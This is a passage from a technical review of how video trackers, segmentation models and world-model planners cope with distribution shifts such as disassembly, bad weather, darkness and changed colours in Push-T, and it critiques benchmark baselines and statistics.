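½ [ ⅓ Σ V + ⅙ |Σ e^(iφ)|² ],

where V is the spread of phases within a group, φ is the group's average phase, and both sums run over the three groups. The first part shrinks as the phases within each group converge. The second is zero when the three averages are 120 degrees apart, because three arrows of equal length pointing in those directions cancel out.

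An ordinary recurrent network with slightly more parameters than the CV-RNN still generalised worse, so size does not explain the CV-RNN's advantage. Extra information might explain it, because the additional term requires the outline of every object in every training frame, while the other models learned only from the correct yes-or-no answers. Without that term, the CV-RNN did not learn to use its phases effectively. The experiments therefore support combining phases with outlines, but they do not show how much the phases contribute alone.

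Muzellec and colleagues also tried SAM 2, a general model from Meta that outlines a marked object and follows it through a video. They reported almost no successes, but they counted a success only when the overlap was above 0.9. FeatureTracker's objects are at most 5 pixels wide, and an outline that misses one column of a 5 × 5 square has an overlap of 0.8. SAM 2 could therefore have followed many targets and still failed this test.

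### Objects that come apart

In *Taking Apart and Putting Together*, Gardenal, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a more drastic change, in which people dismantle or assemble things such as coffee pots, furniture and toy vehicles. As with a change of colour or a rotation, the target stops matching the stored view, but its position in the previous frame remains useful evidence. A ball that turns blue still has one correct position in each frame, whereas unscrewing a coffee pot turns one object into two, and neither appearance nor motion determines which of them is "the target". The tracker has to end one identity and start two more, then do the reverse when someone reassembles the pot. Equivariance can help with rotated images, but it doesn't specify how to split or merge identities.

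The VISTA benchmark has 50 videos with 132 disassemblies and 124 assemblies. It tests SAM 2.1 and its successor SAM 3, both alone and as the base for two methods that detect these events. The earlier method, TubeletGraph, handles only disassembly and searches for missing parts after the tracker has lost an object. The new method, TIPO, checks every frame for both disassembly and assembly. Neither method needs further training on the videos.

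| Method | Overlap, whole video | Overlap, last quarter | Events correct (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2.1 alone | 83.1% | 78.5% | – |
| SAM 2.1 with TubeletGraph | 88.1% | 83.4% | 12.5% |
| SAM 2.1 with TIPO | 90.7% | 88.6% | 44.7% |
| SAM 3 alone | 87.9% | 83.0% | – |
| SAM 3 with TubeletGraph | 89.4% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| SAM 3 with TIPO | 91.4% | 87.8% | 42.5% |

The overlap scores look high because Gardenal and colleagues merge the outlines of all tracked objects before comparing them with the true outlines. SAM 3 can cover every part of a dismantled pot and score well while still labelling the parts as one object. It can't split one tracked object into several, so it gets no score for events. The F1 score is much stricter, because an event counts only if the method gives the right number of objects before and after it, places the event in the right stretch of video, and outlines each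 object with an overlap above 0.5.

TubeletGraph performed worse when SAM 3 replaced SAM 2.1 as its base tracker, even though SAM 3 is the better tracker. TubeletGraph searches for new parts when the base tracker loses an object, which happens less often with SAM 3. It cannot handle assemblies, but even with those excluded, its F1 with SAM 3 rose only to 4.9%, compared with 50.2% for TIPO.

TIPO has to distinguish a divided object from one that something partly hides. It picks a point on each visible piece and has SAM outline the object at that point. For each proposed grouping of the pieces into parts, it then calculates

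score = product over parts of [inner × (1 − outer)].

Here "inner" is the average share of the part covered by the outlines from its own pieces, and "outer" is the share of the remaining pieces covered by those same outlines. Suppose a hand hides the middle of a pen and leaves two equal ends visible. If SAM outlines the whole pen from either end, the grouping "one pen" scores 1 and "two parts" scores 0. If the pen is in two halves and SAM outlines only one half at a time, "one pen" scores 0.5 and "two parts" scores 1.

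A vision-language model then compares the current frame with earlier ones and accepts or rejects the best proposal. With SAM 3, this check raised F1 from 33.4% to 42.5%. Even so, TIPO found only 44.7% of the events in an average video, and about half of the events it reported were wrong.

The annotators used SAM 3 to help draw the correct outlines, which may favour SAM 3 in the overlap scores. SAM 3 had no advantage in detecting events, where TIPO scored slightly higher with SAM 2.1. These videos are strictly out-of-distribution only if such events were rare in SAM's training data. Training on more examples would not be enough to fix the problem, because a tracker that can only continue an existing identity cannot report that one object has become two.

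## How do trackers fare in darkness, bad weather and unfamiliar scenes?

Researchers usually test how well trackers generalise in real video either by keeping some kinds of object out of the training videos or by tagging the test videos with difficulties such as rotation and reporting a score for each tag. Neither method isolates darkness or bad weather, so newer benchmarks add footage recorded in those conditions.

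### Unseen kinds of object

*GOT-10k* (2018) collects real videos of more than 560 classes of moving object. No class appears in both the training and test videos, a rule its creators call the one-shot protocol. They keep the test answers private so that developers cannot tune their trackers on them. *BackTrack* (2023) points out that the training and test classes overlap completely in LaSOT and TrackingNet, two other large collections.

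Trackers can misjudge when to update their stored view of a target if its class is unfamiliar. STARK-ST and MixFormer use a learned confidence score to decide, which improved their average overlap on GOT-10k by less than 1%. *BackTrack* describes a method that instead tracks the candidate view backwards through the video and checks whether the backward path matches the forward one. This helped more on GOT-10k, perhaps because comparing paths depends less on what the object is.

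The one-shot protocol works only if developers train on GOT-10k alone, but many add other videos. *TaCo* (Wei, Liu and Tang, 2026) tested three trackers for low-power devices, each trained with and without other videos.

| Tracker | Average overlap, trained on GOT-10k only | Average overlap, trained on four collections |
|---|---|---|
| TaCo-T (smallest) | 61.8% | 66.3% |
| TaCo-S | 65.6% | 67.0% |
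| TaCo-B (largest) | 66.7% | 69.5% |

The gains of 1.4 to 4.5 points cannot be attributed to familiar classes alone, because the mixed training also used more varied data and a longer schedule. ImageNet pretraining may also have made some "unseen" classes familiar. GOT-10k has no matching test on familiar classes, so it provides an OOD score but no measure of how much performance drops or is retained on unseen classes.

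### How to read an attribute chart

*LaSOT* (2018) reports scores separately for videos with attributes such as rotation, motion blur and illumination variation. Wei and colleagues used 14 of these attributes to compare 18 trackers. For each attribute, they calculated precision, with a limit of 20 pixels, on the videos with that tag, then plotted

scaled score = tracker's precision / highest precision of the 18 trackers.

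TaCo-B came first on seven attributes, including rotation, deformation and partial occlusion. On rotation, it led three trackers of similar overall accuracy by 3.6 to 4.3 points. Its precision across all of LaSOT was about 2.5 points higher than theirs, so only 1 to 2 points of that lead are specific to rotation. UETrack-S came first on six attributes, and TaCo-B was 0.9 to 2.6 points behind it on illumination variation, motion blur, viewpoint change and four others.

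Wei and colleagues suggest that TaCo-B copes with rotation because it compares separate parts of the target, many of which stay visible as the outline changes. They call this a hypothesis and say the chart alone is not enough to test it. TaCo-B never updates its first-frame view of the target, which could explain why it does less well when the light changes.

A controlled test would compare a tracker's scores on the same video with and without the change. Videos tagged "illumination variation" also differ from the others in their objects, backgrounds and motion, and one video can have several tags. If most of these videos contain fast motion, a low score on them may have little to do with lighting. The tags also don't mark a distribution shift, since LaSOT's training videos may contain as much rotation as its test videos.

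Scaling to the best tracker also hides how hard each attribute is. If the best precision is 70% under rotation and 40% under full occlusion, a tracker that scores 63% and 36% appears at 90% on both, although it loses the target far more often under occlusion. The chart's axis starts at 65%, which makes gaps look larger. A tracker at 90% of the best score sits only 71% of the way from the centre to the edge.

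### Outlining objects in rain, fog and snow

Lee, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Promptable Video Object Segmentation*, tested versions of SAM 2, Meta's model for outlining a marked object and following it through a video. The benchmark, RobustPVOS, has two sources of real footage:

- ACDC-Video, with 149 clips recorded in fog, snow, rain and at night;
- MVSeg, with 202 clips, from which the team selected a harder subset called MVSeg-adv, with low light, rain, snow, noise and motion blur.

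The team drew or corrected outlines for more than 2,500 objects. It left out clips with mild conditions or static objects, so the scores measure performance on difficult footage rather than in typical bad weather.

For a controlled comparison, the team also made 507 corrupted clips from YouTube-VOS, a standard collection. The eight effects were colour changes, Gaussian noise, ISO noise, motion blur, resampling blur, fog, rain and snow. Each effect's strength varies smoothly from frame to frame, as it might in real rain.

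The score is the average of region overlap and contour accuracy, which measures how closely the predicted outline follows the true one.

| Method | YouTube-VOS, clean | YouTube-VOS, corrupted | MVSeg-adv | ACDC-Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2 | 82.2% | 78.7% | 69.6% | 63.5% |
| Image restoration (URIE), then SAM 2 | – | 78.6% | 69.6% | 60.9% |
| Image restoration (AirNet), then SAM 2 | – | 78.6% | 69.1% | 59.8% |
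| SAM 2 with GaRA, a frame-by-frame adapter | 79.8% | 78.1% | 69.7% | 61.3% |
| SAM 2 with MoGA, the new adapter | 82.6% | 79.9% | 71.8% | 64.5% |

Synthetic corruption lowered SAM 2's score by 3.5 points, a retention of 0.96. Its scores on the real clips are much lower, but the difference doesn't measure the weather's effect, because the real clips show other scenes and objects and the ACDC-Video score averages over classes instead of clips. Clear-weather recordings of the same streets would provide a baseline. Lee and colleagues report only one score per dataset, so their results don't show whether fog, snow or darkness lowers scores the most.

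Cleaning up the images first did not help, and on ACDC-Video it lowered the score by up to 3.7 points. The synthetic test showed almost none of this drop, but it ranked MoGA first and plain SAM 2 second, as ACDC-Video did. That made it a better guide here than simple image edits were in the camera-path study described earlier.

MoGA relies on SAM 2's memory, which keeps a short summary of each object from earlier frames. The adapter has 128 small corrections to SAM 2's calculations, and a small network reads an object's summary and switches each correction on or off. For an input x and one stored summary of object o, the output is

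h = Wx + Σ z_i b_i (a_i · x),

where W is SAM 2's original weight matrix, a_i and b_i define correction i, and z_i is 1 if the network switches it on for object o and 0 if not. A distant car in fog can therefore get different corrections from a pedestrian near the camera.

On the corrupted clips, MoGA recovered 1.2 of the 3.5 points that SAM 2 had lost. MoGA had trained on the same eight effects used in those clips, so the real clips are a better test of transfer. It gained 2.2 points on the real clips in MVSeg-adv and 1.0 on those in ACDC-Video, where region overlap rose only from 49.8% to 50.3%.

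Much of the benefit seems to come from training on corrupted video rather than from the object-specific switching. On MVSeg-adv, MoGA scored 71.8%, compared with 70.9% for an ordinary adapter that treats every object alike and 71.5% for retraining all of SAM 2. Lee and colleagues do not report how much scores varied between training runs, so the 0.3-point gap between MoGA and full retraining could be chance. MoGA's clearer advantage is that it trains 1.1 million parameters, while full retraining updates 80.9 million.

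Longer videos lowered scores more than synthetic corruption did. When the team joined clips of about 6 seconds into sequences of about 42 seconds, SAM 2 fell from 69.6% to 52.3% and MoGA from 71.8% to 56.2%. The team did not repeat this with clear videos, so it is unclear whether bad weather made the drop larger.

### Following points through corrupted video

Point trackers follow chosen spots, such as the corner of a window, instead of whole objects. *Probing and Leveraging Video Diffusion Transformer Features for Robust Point Tracking* (Son, An and colleagues, 2025) compares how well different encoders support this in difficult footage. The score is the share of visible points that a tracker places within 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels of their true positions, averaged over the five distances.

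The team first compared encoders without training them further. A program took each point's encoding from the first frame and searched later frames for the best match. The team added motion blur from ImageNet-C to the test videos, which came from the standard TAP-Vid-DAVIS set.

| Encoder | Clean | Mildest blur | Strongest blur | Retention, strongest blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-5B (generates videos) | 49.7% | 48.6% | 39.5% | 0.79 |
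| DINOv3-7B (trained on images) | 42.6% | 42.2% | 38.1% | 0.89 |
| TAPIR (trained for point tracking) | 44.3% | 42.7% | 40.1% | 0.91 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (generates images) | 38.9% | 32.5% | 20.7% | 0.53 |

Son and colleagues conclude that video-diffusion models, which learn to generate videos by removing noise, have the most robust features of any general-purpose encoder. One such model, CogVideoX-5B, scored high under blur, which supports their conclusion if robustness means a high score. But its score fell more than DINOv3-7B's did, and TAPIR overtook it at the strongest blur level. A smaller video generator, WAN-1.3B, scored only 27.5% at that level.

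The team then built DiTracker, which combines features from the smaller CogVideoX-2B with an ordinary image network and the final stages of an existing tracker, CoTracker3. The next table gives scores under moderate corruption (level 2 of 5).

| Tracker | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Snow | Fog | Average of 11 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTracker3 | 76.8% | 68.5% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 69.2% |
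| DiTracker | 78.0% | 72.8% | 65.0% | 73.1% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| TAPNext | 76.6% | 75.4% | 67.4% | 63.9% | 70.8% | 70.2% |
| Track-On2 | 79.9% | 69.0% | 53.7% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 69.7% |

The trackers average within 2 points of one another but have very different weaknesses. Track-On2 lost about 1 point in snow and 26 under motion blur, while TAPNext handled noise best and snow worst. DiTracker beat CoTracker3 by about 4 points under noise but by less than 1 under motion blur.

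DiTracker leads CoTracker3 by an average of 1.9 points under corruption and 1.2 on clean video, so little of its lead is specific to corruption. Its lead under corruption is much larger when both train only on Kubric, a source of computer-generated scenes. DiTracker then averaged 69.6% under corruption and CoTracker3 61.1%, although they were only 2.4 points apart on clean video. With training also limited to Kubric, replacing the encoder of another tracker, AllTracker, with WAN-1.3B raised its average under corruption from 65.7% to 71.4%.

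These results are good evidence that video-diffusion features can make up for a lack of real tracking data. They are weaker evidence of generalisation to unseen conditions, because CogVideoX was trained on roughly 2 billion images and 35 million videos, which may well have included snow, blur and noisy footage.

The team also used ITTO-MOSE, a set of real videos with varied motion and objects that often disappear and return. DiTracker scored 59.0% and CoTracker3 55.8%, while Track-On2 and AllTracker did about as well as DiTracker. In the comparison of untrained matching, CogVideoX-5B's score fell from 48.0% on static points to 23.3% on fast ones, and from 47.5% on points that never reappeared to 25.0% on those that often did. ITTO-MOSE sorts individual point paths, which is more precise than tagging whole videos, but fast points may still differ from slow ones in other ways.

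### Night flights

UAVDark135 tests whether trackers can follow objects in night-time video from drones. *MATrack* (2025) reports an average overlap of 62.4% and a precision of 77.5% for a tracker designed for this task. NAT2021-L tests tracking in the dark over long videos, each with more than 1,400 frames.

Calculating how much darkness reduces performance would require a daytime score for the same flights to compare with the 62.4%. Darkening daytime footage would provide matched pairs, but it would not reproduce the noise or light sources of a night scene. Night is also not necessarily out-of-distribution for a tracker designed for night use.

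Claims to have the best night-time tracker also depend on which other trackers the developers chose for comparison. *MATrack* claims a strong lead over all the trackers in its comparison on DarkTrack2021, a third benchmark. *DPTrack* (2025), from the same month, claims to clearly outperform 13 leading trackers on that benchmark.

### Trackers that steer

Active trackers also control the camera or robot. If a robot follows the wrong person around a corner, its target may never come back into view.

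In *Towards Distraction-Robust Active Visual Tracking*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2021) tested trackers in simulation, with and without other moving figures. A tracker called DiMP, connected to a simple steering program, succeeded in every run in a plain room containing only the target. When other figures were present, it easily lost the target after one of them blocked its view. Another tracker, AD-VAT, was competitive when the target was alone but tended to follow whatever moved. A tracker can therefore do well with a single target without recognising it.

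Zhong and colleagues trained one version of their tracker against a target and distractors that had learned to mislead it, and another against figures that followed a fixed script. With four scripted distractors, the first version succeeded in 54% of runs and the second in 53%. With two distractors that actively tried to mislead the tracker, the first succeeded in 44% of runs and the second in 8%, a weakness that did not show up in the scripted test. All the trackers also did worse in a simulated city and car park that they had not trained in.

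Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TrackVLA*, describe a vision-language-action model that takes an instruction such as "Follow the man in a black suit" and plans a robot's path. They tested it without further training on Gym-UnrealCV, a public set of simulated tasks.

| Task | TrackVLA | EVT (previous best) |
|---|---|---|
| Single target | 100% | 95% |
| Unseen objects | 100% | 96% |
| Identical distractors | 91% | 81% |

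The two perfect scores show that TrackVLA can follow a lone target reliably in these environments. It might still fail occasionally, because a tracker that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs in a row. The change to unseen objects was evidently not hard, since EVT did no worse on them than on familiar ones, so the scores show little about the effect of new objects.

Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, EVT-Bench, is more demanding. It has 101 indoor test scenes that do not appear in training, with simulated people as targets. TrackVLA succeeded in 85.1% of runs with simple instructions, 57.6% with distractors and a detailed description of the target, and 50.2% with distractors identical to the target. It collided with something in 17.1% of the runs with identical distractors, compared with 1.7% of the simplest runs. The benchmark has no score for familiar scenes,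 so the effect of a new building on performance is unknown. The training and test scenes also use the same simulator and the same method of generating people.

TrackVLA needed more than simulated practice to tell real people apart. When Wang and colleagues asked it to distinguish between two people it had not seen before, a version trained without question-answering data was right 62.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding 855,000 question-answering samples, many based on real images and videos, raised this to 80.7%. The researchers also ran TrackVLA on a real robot in cluttered rooms, in dim light and among several people, but their main results give examples from these trials instead of success rates.

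## Do models that predict what happens next cope with changed scenes?

A tracker estimates where an object is now, whereas a world model predicts where it will be after a proposed movement. A planner then uses that prediction to choose movements. Changing an object's colour can still lead to a bad plan, even if the object remains easy to see.

### How a world model produces a plan

The planning models discussed here have two learned parts. An encoder E turns a camera image o into a list of numbers s, the latent state. A predictor P takes that state and an action a and estimates the next state:

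s₀ = E(o₀), sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ).

The user supplies the goal as a picture, which the same encoder turns into a goal state s_g. The planner then looks for the actions whose predicted final state lies nearest to it, usually by minimising

J = ‖s_H − s_g‖²,

where H is the number of predicted steps.

In the Push-T tests by Maes and colleagues, the planner starts with 300 random action sequences, each five predictions long. It keeps the 30 sequences with the best predicted outcomes, draws 300 new ones around their average, and repeats this 30 times. The simulator then carries out all 25 steps of the resulting sequence before the planner receives another view of the scene. An attempt lasts at most 50 steps, so the planner can correct a bad plan only once.

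A new colour can break this loop. Suppose an encoder describes a scene by the block's position p and the background's brightness b, and b was 1 in every training video. A push of size a moves the block by a. The predictor may have learned the correct rule for the block's new position, p + a, or the rule p + ab, because both make perfect predictions when b is 1. Now the background darkens to b = 0.5 and the goal is 10 units away. The second rule predicts half the real movement, so the planner chooses pushes that add up to 20 and the block ends 10 units past the goal.

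The loop can also fail earlier, if the block no longer stands out from the background and the encoding doesn't capture its position. The goal picture may also still have the old colours, which adds a difference to J that no action can remove. That difference would be harmless if it were constant, because it would raise J equally for every plan, but learned encodings rarely separate colour from position cleanly enough to keep it constant.

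### Push-T with one property changed

The block-colour test described earlier was one of 13 that Maes and colleagues ran on Push-T. They tested LeWM, DINO-WM and PLDM. DINO-WM uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder, while LeWM and PLDM learn their own encoders. PLDM has more terms in its training objective than LeWM. The simulator changed one property of the scene at the start of each attempt and kept it fixed throughout. In the table, the "anchor" is a green T drawn on the canvas, and the agent is the disc that pushes the block.

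| Changed property | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of anchor | 14.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Colour of agent | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Colour of block | 22.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Colour of canvas | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Size of anchor | 26.0% | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| Size of agent | 22.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Size of block | 20.0% | 18.0% | 16.0% |
| Angle of anchor | 20.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
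| Angle of agent | 14.0% | 22.0% | 12.0% |
| Position of anchor | 32.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Shape of agent | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |
| Shape of block | 12.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Velocity of agent | 16.0% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

A new canvas colour had the largest effect on LeWM and PLDM, whose success rates both fell from 50.8% to 6.0%. DINO-WM's fell from 20.0% to 10.0%. The low scores for a changed anchor are more surprising, because the goal in these tests is a later frame of the same recording. The anchor therefore does not mark where the block should go, and a planner could ignore it.

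Most of the ranking within each column is uncertain. If each changed condition had 50 attempts, as assumed earlier, two success rates near 20% must differ by about 16 percentage points before chance is unlikely to explain the gap. PLDM's 52.0% with a new agent shape differs clearly from its other scores. DINO-WM's halved score under a new canvas colour could be due to chance, since it means 5 successes instead of 10.

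In a separate test, Maes and colleagues varied the canvas colour continuously. LeWM's success rate stayed high near the original white and was fairly high for greens, but it collapsed for strong reds, blues and purples. The researchers suggest that green did less harm because the anchor had made it familiar. They also covered parts of the picture with coloured squares. All the models they tested tolerated a few squares but soon failed as more were added.

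### Why the starting scores are low

In the unchanged row, starts and goals come from random movements instead of the expert demonstrations used in training. On expert data, LeWM succeeded in 94% of attempts, PLDM in 78% and DINO-WM in 92%. Both tests set the goal 25 steps after the start, so the gap probably arises because random movements lead to arrangements of agent and block that an expert seldom produces.

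For DINO-WM, these unfamiliar arrangements apparently cost 72 points, far more than any later change to the scene.

An earlier version of the study, *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It lists the same 13 scores for DINO-WM under changed properties but compares them with a baseline of 94.0% on expert data. It also reports a success rate of 12.0% on random recordings without any visual change. With a new block colour, DINO-WM scores 18%, which is 76 points below the expert baseline, 2 points below the 20.0% in the later table, and 6 points above the 12.0% on random recordings.

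Even the 50.8% for LeWM may be the wrong baseline. The agent is normally a disc, and a plain disc looks the same at every angle, yet LeWM scored only 14.0% when the simulator changed the agent's angle. The unchanged row may therefore differ from the others in something besides appearance, such as the choice of starts and goals. If so, the effect of colour is smaller than the table suggests. The test with continuously varied canvas colours is better evidence that colour matters to LeWM, because it compares many colours under one procedure.

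### Why prediction error does not identify failed plans

Maes and colleagues tested whether measuring a model's prediction error could help identify failures. They used 256 attempts in each of four conditions: expert recordings from the training data, other expert recordings, random recordings, and random recordings with all the properties changed at once. Average prediction error rose as conditions became less familiar. Within each condition, however, successful and failed attempts had largely overlapping errors for both LeWM and PLDM.

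They conclude that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the prediction error, are the main cause of failed plans. Predictions still matter because a planner needs them to rank candidate plans correctly, which average error does not measure. Suppose plan A would end 2 units from the goal and plan B 5 units. A predictor that estimates 12 and 15 is wrong by 10 units each time but still ranks A first. One that estimates 3.6 and 3.4 is wrong by only 1.6 units each time but ranks B first.

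The prediction error also depends on the model's own encoding, because researchers compare the predicted state with the encoding of the next real image. If the encoding no longer contains the block's position, the error can be low and the plan will still fail.

Searching for the actions with the best predicted outcome can also fail, because the search may settle on actions that turn out worse than predicted. TD-MPC2, another model in the study, succeeded in only 12% of attempts on expert data. It quickly reached states that the training data didn't cover, and Maes and colleagues suspect that its unfamiliar actions led to inaccurate predictions.

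### Dividing the scene into objects

If an encoding has a separate part for each object, changing the block's colour should alter only the block's part. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with SlotContrast-WM. Its encoder takes frozen features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and sorts them into a few slots, ideally one per object. The model succeeded in 84.7% of ordinary Push-T attempts, averaged over three random seeds.

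The team then changed one property at a time, for example by making the white background red, blue or black. When objects changed colour, SlotContrast-WM kept the highest success rates, while DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour was hard for all three models, especially LeWM, which represents the whole image as a single vector. Every model failed when an object's shape changed. A new shape alters where the agent touches the block and how the block then moves, so the model needs to do more than recognise the object.

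DINO-WM looks much stronger here than in the stable-worldmodel table, probably because its starting score there was low. LeWM is sensitive to colour in both studies.

Slots may explain only part of SlotContrast-WM's results. DINO-WM has no slots but was nearly as robust, and Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute robustness to new appearances mainly to the pretrained features both models use. The two models also use different generations of DINO, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the slots.

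In ordinary scenes, planning success correlated at 0.96 with a measure of how well the slots separated objects, across versions of the slot encoder saved during training. Once the separation was good, further improvement brought little. Clean slots were also not essential on Push-T. An older encoder, VideoSAUR, often split one object across several slots, but it still reached 85.3% success when the model also received the agent's position and trained with some slots hidden.

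On OGBench-Cube, where a simulated robot arm moves a cube, SlotContrast-WM and DINO-WM stayed close to their usual success rates under every change. LeWM coped fairly well with new object colours and cube sizes, but its success rate fell close to that of random movements when the floor colour changed or the camera turned by 5 degrees. Random movements succeed 48% of the time on this task because an attempt counts as successful whenever the cube ends within 4 centimetres of its target, wherever the arm is. SlotContrast-WM scored 72.7% without any change, only about 25 points above random movements, which limits how large a drop the test could show.

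### Training an encoder to ignore the background

Pretrained features contain much information that a planner does not need. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) adds a second encoder that reduces the 384 numbers DINOv2 gives for each image patch to 32. This encoder is meant to keep what affects future movement and discard the rest.

The method borrows from bisimulation, a theory that treats two states as equivalent if they lead to the same future. For the reduced encodings w and w′ of two scenes, with actions a and a′, training penalises

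( ‖w − w′‖ − γ ‖P(w, a) − P(w′, a′)‖ )²,

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The distance between two encodings should match the discounted distance between their predicted successors. A maze with a checked background and the same maze with a plain one develop in the same way, so their encodings should coincide.

Giving every scene the same encoding would also reduce this penalty to zero. Toso and colleagues prevent that with another term that keeps the encodings spread out. They exempt the direction in which the encodings vary most from this term, because that direction mainly reflects the background in their pretrained encoders.

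They tested the model on PointMaze, where a planner steers a ball through a maze. The rates below for changed scenes are calculated from the relative losses they report. The middle column shows DINO-WM trained with randomly altered backgrounds in 40% of the data.

| Scene | DINO-WM | DINO-WM, varied backgrounds | JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| Slight colour change | 72% | 82% | 80% |
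| Colour gradient | 60% | 82% | 76% |
| Large colour change | 56% | 68% | 86% |
| Large colour gradient | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Moving coloured dots | 78% | 82% | 82% |

JEPA-Bisim kept its original success rate in every scene, within the margin of error for 50 attempts. Its apparent improvement under a large colour change is small enough to be due to chance. Training on varied backgrounds worked equally well for mild changes but less well for the two large changes, which went beyond the variation in training.

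On Push-T, with only 1,000 training samples, JEPA-Bisim did better than DINO-WM on average in changed scenes but worse in ordinary ones. JEPA-Bisim succeeded in 36% of ordinary attempts and DINO-WM in 48%. Averaged over the five changed scenes, JEPA-Bisim scored about 33% and DINO-WM about 25%. DINO-WM was still level or slightly ahead in the two mildest changes but fell far behind in the other three, scoring 12% with moving dots.

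It is unclear how much the bisimulation penalty contributes, because the training scenes had their normal background and the penalty never compared two backgrounds. Much of the effect could come from compression to 32 numbers, or from the exemption for the direction that mainly reflects the background. The paper's mathematical guarantee does not show how much the penalty contributes, because it assumes that the encoder already preserves the right distances between any two scenes, including scenes with new backgrounds.

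Pretraining seems necessary too. A version that learned its visual encoder from scratch scored 68% in the original maze and about 26% after a large colour change. None of the tests changed the physics, so they do not show whether the encoder keeps details that matter when an object's shape or weight changes.

### Planning from degraded images

In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) examined the encoder's original training by comparing four frozen video encoders of matched size. Two were versions of V-JEPA, which learns by predicting the encodings of hidden parts of a video. The other two were VideoMAEv2, which learns by reconstructing hidden pixels, and VideoPrism, which learns partly by matching videos with text and partly by predicting hidden content.

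The team attached the same small predictor and planner to each encoder and trained the predictor on two simulated tasks for a robot arm, opening a drawer and closing a door. With clean images, both V-JEPA models succeeded almost every time, while the planner failed most attempts with the other two. With corrupted or partly hidden images, the numbers of successes in 180 attempts were:

- V-JEPA 2.1: 83
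- VideoPrism: 12
- VideoMAEv2: 1

V-JEPA 2.1 did far better than the other models, but it still failed more than half of its attempts, compared with almost none on clean images. On a task that the predictor had never trained on, the V-JEPA models kept about nine tenths of their success rate, while VideoPrism completed 5 of 40 attempts and VideoMAEv2 completed none.

Tests of the encoders alone suggest why VideoPrism failed. When the team blanked out many small blocks of a video, VideoPrism's encodings barely changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.98 to those of the clean video. A classifier that used those encodings to name the action was right only 2.7% of the time. V-JEPA 2.1's encodings changed more, but its classifier was right 46.1% of the time. As with retention, stability alone is a poor measure, because an encoding can stay almost constant by leaving out the details that distinguish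 one action from another.

Alrasheed and colleagues found a related result with videos played backwards, where a useful encoding should change so that "pushing" becomes "pulling". They scored each model by multiplying how far its encoding moved by the share of changed answers that switched to the opposite action. The V-JEPA models scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and 9 times as high as VideoPrism. Encoding the direction of time should help a model predict what happens next, but this test does not prove that it caused the better planning.

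The researchers attribute V-JEPA's advantage to predicting encodings instead of pixels. The amount of training data does not seem to explain it, since the first V-JEPA had about a tenth as much data as V-JEPA 2 and performed similarly. The encoders also differ in training content, image resolution and clip length.

LeWM and PLDM suggest that predicting encodings is not enough for robustness, because they do this too and still fail easily when scenes change. They learned from a single simulated task, whereas V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Broad pretraining is not enough either, since VideoPrism and VideoMAEv2 did so badly. Robust planning may need both, but these studies did not vary the two independently. V-JEPA was tested on blur, noise and missing patches, so its results do not show how it would handle the Push-T changes, such as a new canvas colour.

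### Motion outside the trained range

Some developers propose video generators as world models because a generator that continues a video correctly must in some way account for how objects move. Kang, Yue and colleagues tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). They trained generators on simulated videos of balls that moved steadily, collided or fell along a curve, so they could compare each generated path with the laws of motion.

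The generators were almost perfectly accurate for speeds and sizes within the trained range. Outside that range, errors were about ten times as large or more, and neither larger models nor more data fixed them.

The generator did better with new combinations of familiar objects. The team built scenes from eight kinds of object, with four kinds in each scene, and kept some combinations for the test. Training on a wider variety of combinations helped, as in the car experiments described earlier. People judged 67% of the test videos physically implausible when the generator had trained on 6 combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60.

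Kang and colleagues argue that the generators copied the nearest training example instead of learning a general law. In one test, they trained a generator only on fast balls and then showed it the first frames of a slow one, and the generated ball sped up. When the training videos also included mirror images, in which fast balls moved the other way, the slow ball sometimes reversed direction. A ball moving steadily would not reverse, but the closest training example may have been a fast ball moving the opposite way.

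The team paired two properties in training and then tested the model on new pairings, to find out which properties decide the closest match. When all the balls in training had one colour and all the squares another, the model turned a square in the balls' colour into a ball. Colour had the most influence, followed by size, speed and shape. This test has a correct answer, unlike the image of a cat with elephant skin, because an object should keep both its colour and its shape.

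This order describes which training example a generator copies, and it need not match the order of difficulty for a planner. Shape came last in the video study, but every model tested by Nazirjonov and colleagues failed on new shapes, because they changed the physics of contact. The 2024 generators were also trained from scratch on simple drawings, so their failures may not carry over to systems with broad pretraining. However, Maes and colleagues cite work from 2026 that raises the same underlying concern, in which sequence models fitted paths accurately without recovering the local laws that produced them.

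### Predicting in a rotated scene

A predictor has to cope with rotated movements as well as rotated objects. If a table seen from above turns by some angle g, and every push turns with it, the outcome should turn by the same angle. In the terms defined earlier, the predictor should be equivariant:

P(gs, ga) = g P(s, a).

Suppose a block at (3, 0) receives a push of (1, 0) and moves to (4, 0). Rotating the whole scene a quarter turn anticlockwise about the origin puts the block at (0, 3) and changes the push to (0, 1), so the block should move to (0, 4). A model trained only on pushes to the right may have learned only to add the first number of the push to the first number of the position. It would then predict that the block stays at (0, 3). Rotating the picture but not the push creates a different problem, in which the block should move to (1, 3).

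Averaging makes any predictor exactly equivariant to quarter turns:

P̄(s, a) = ¼ Σ g⁻¹ P(gs, ga), with the sum over turns of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.
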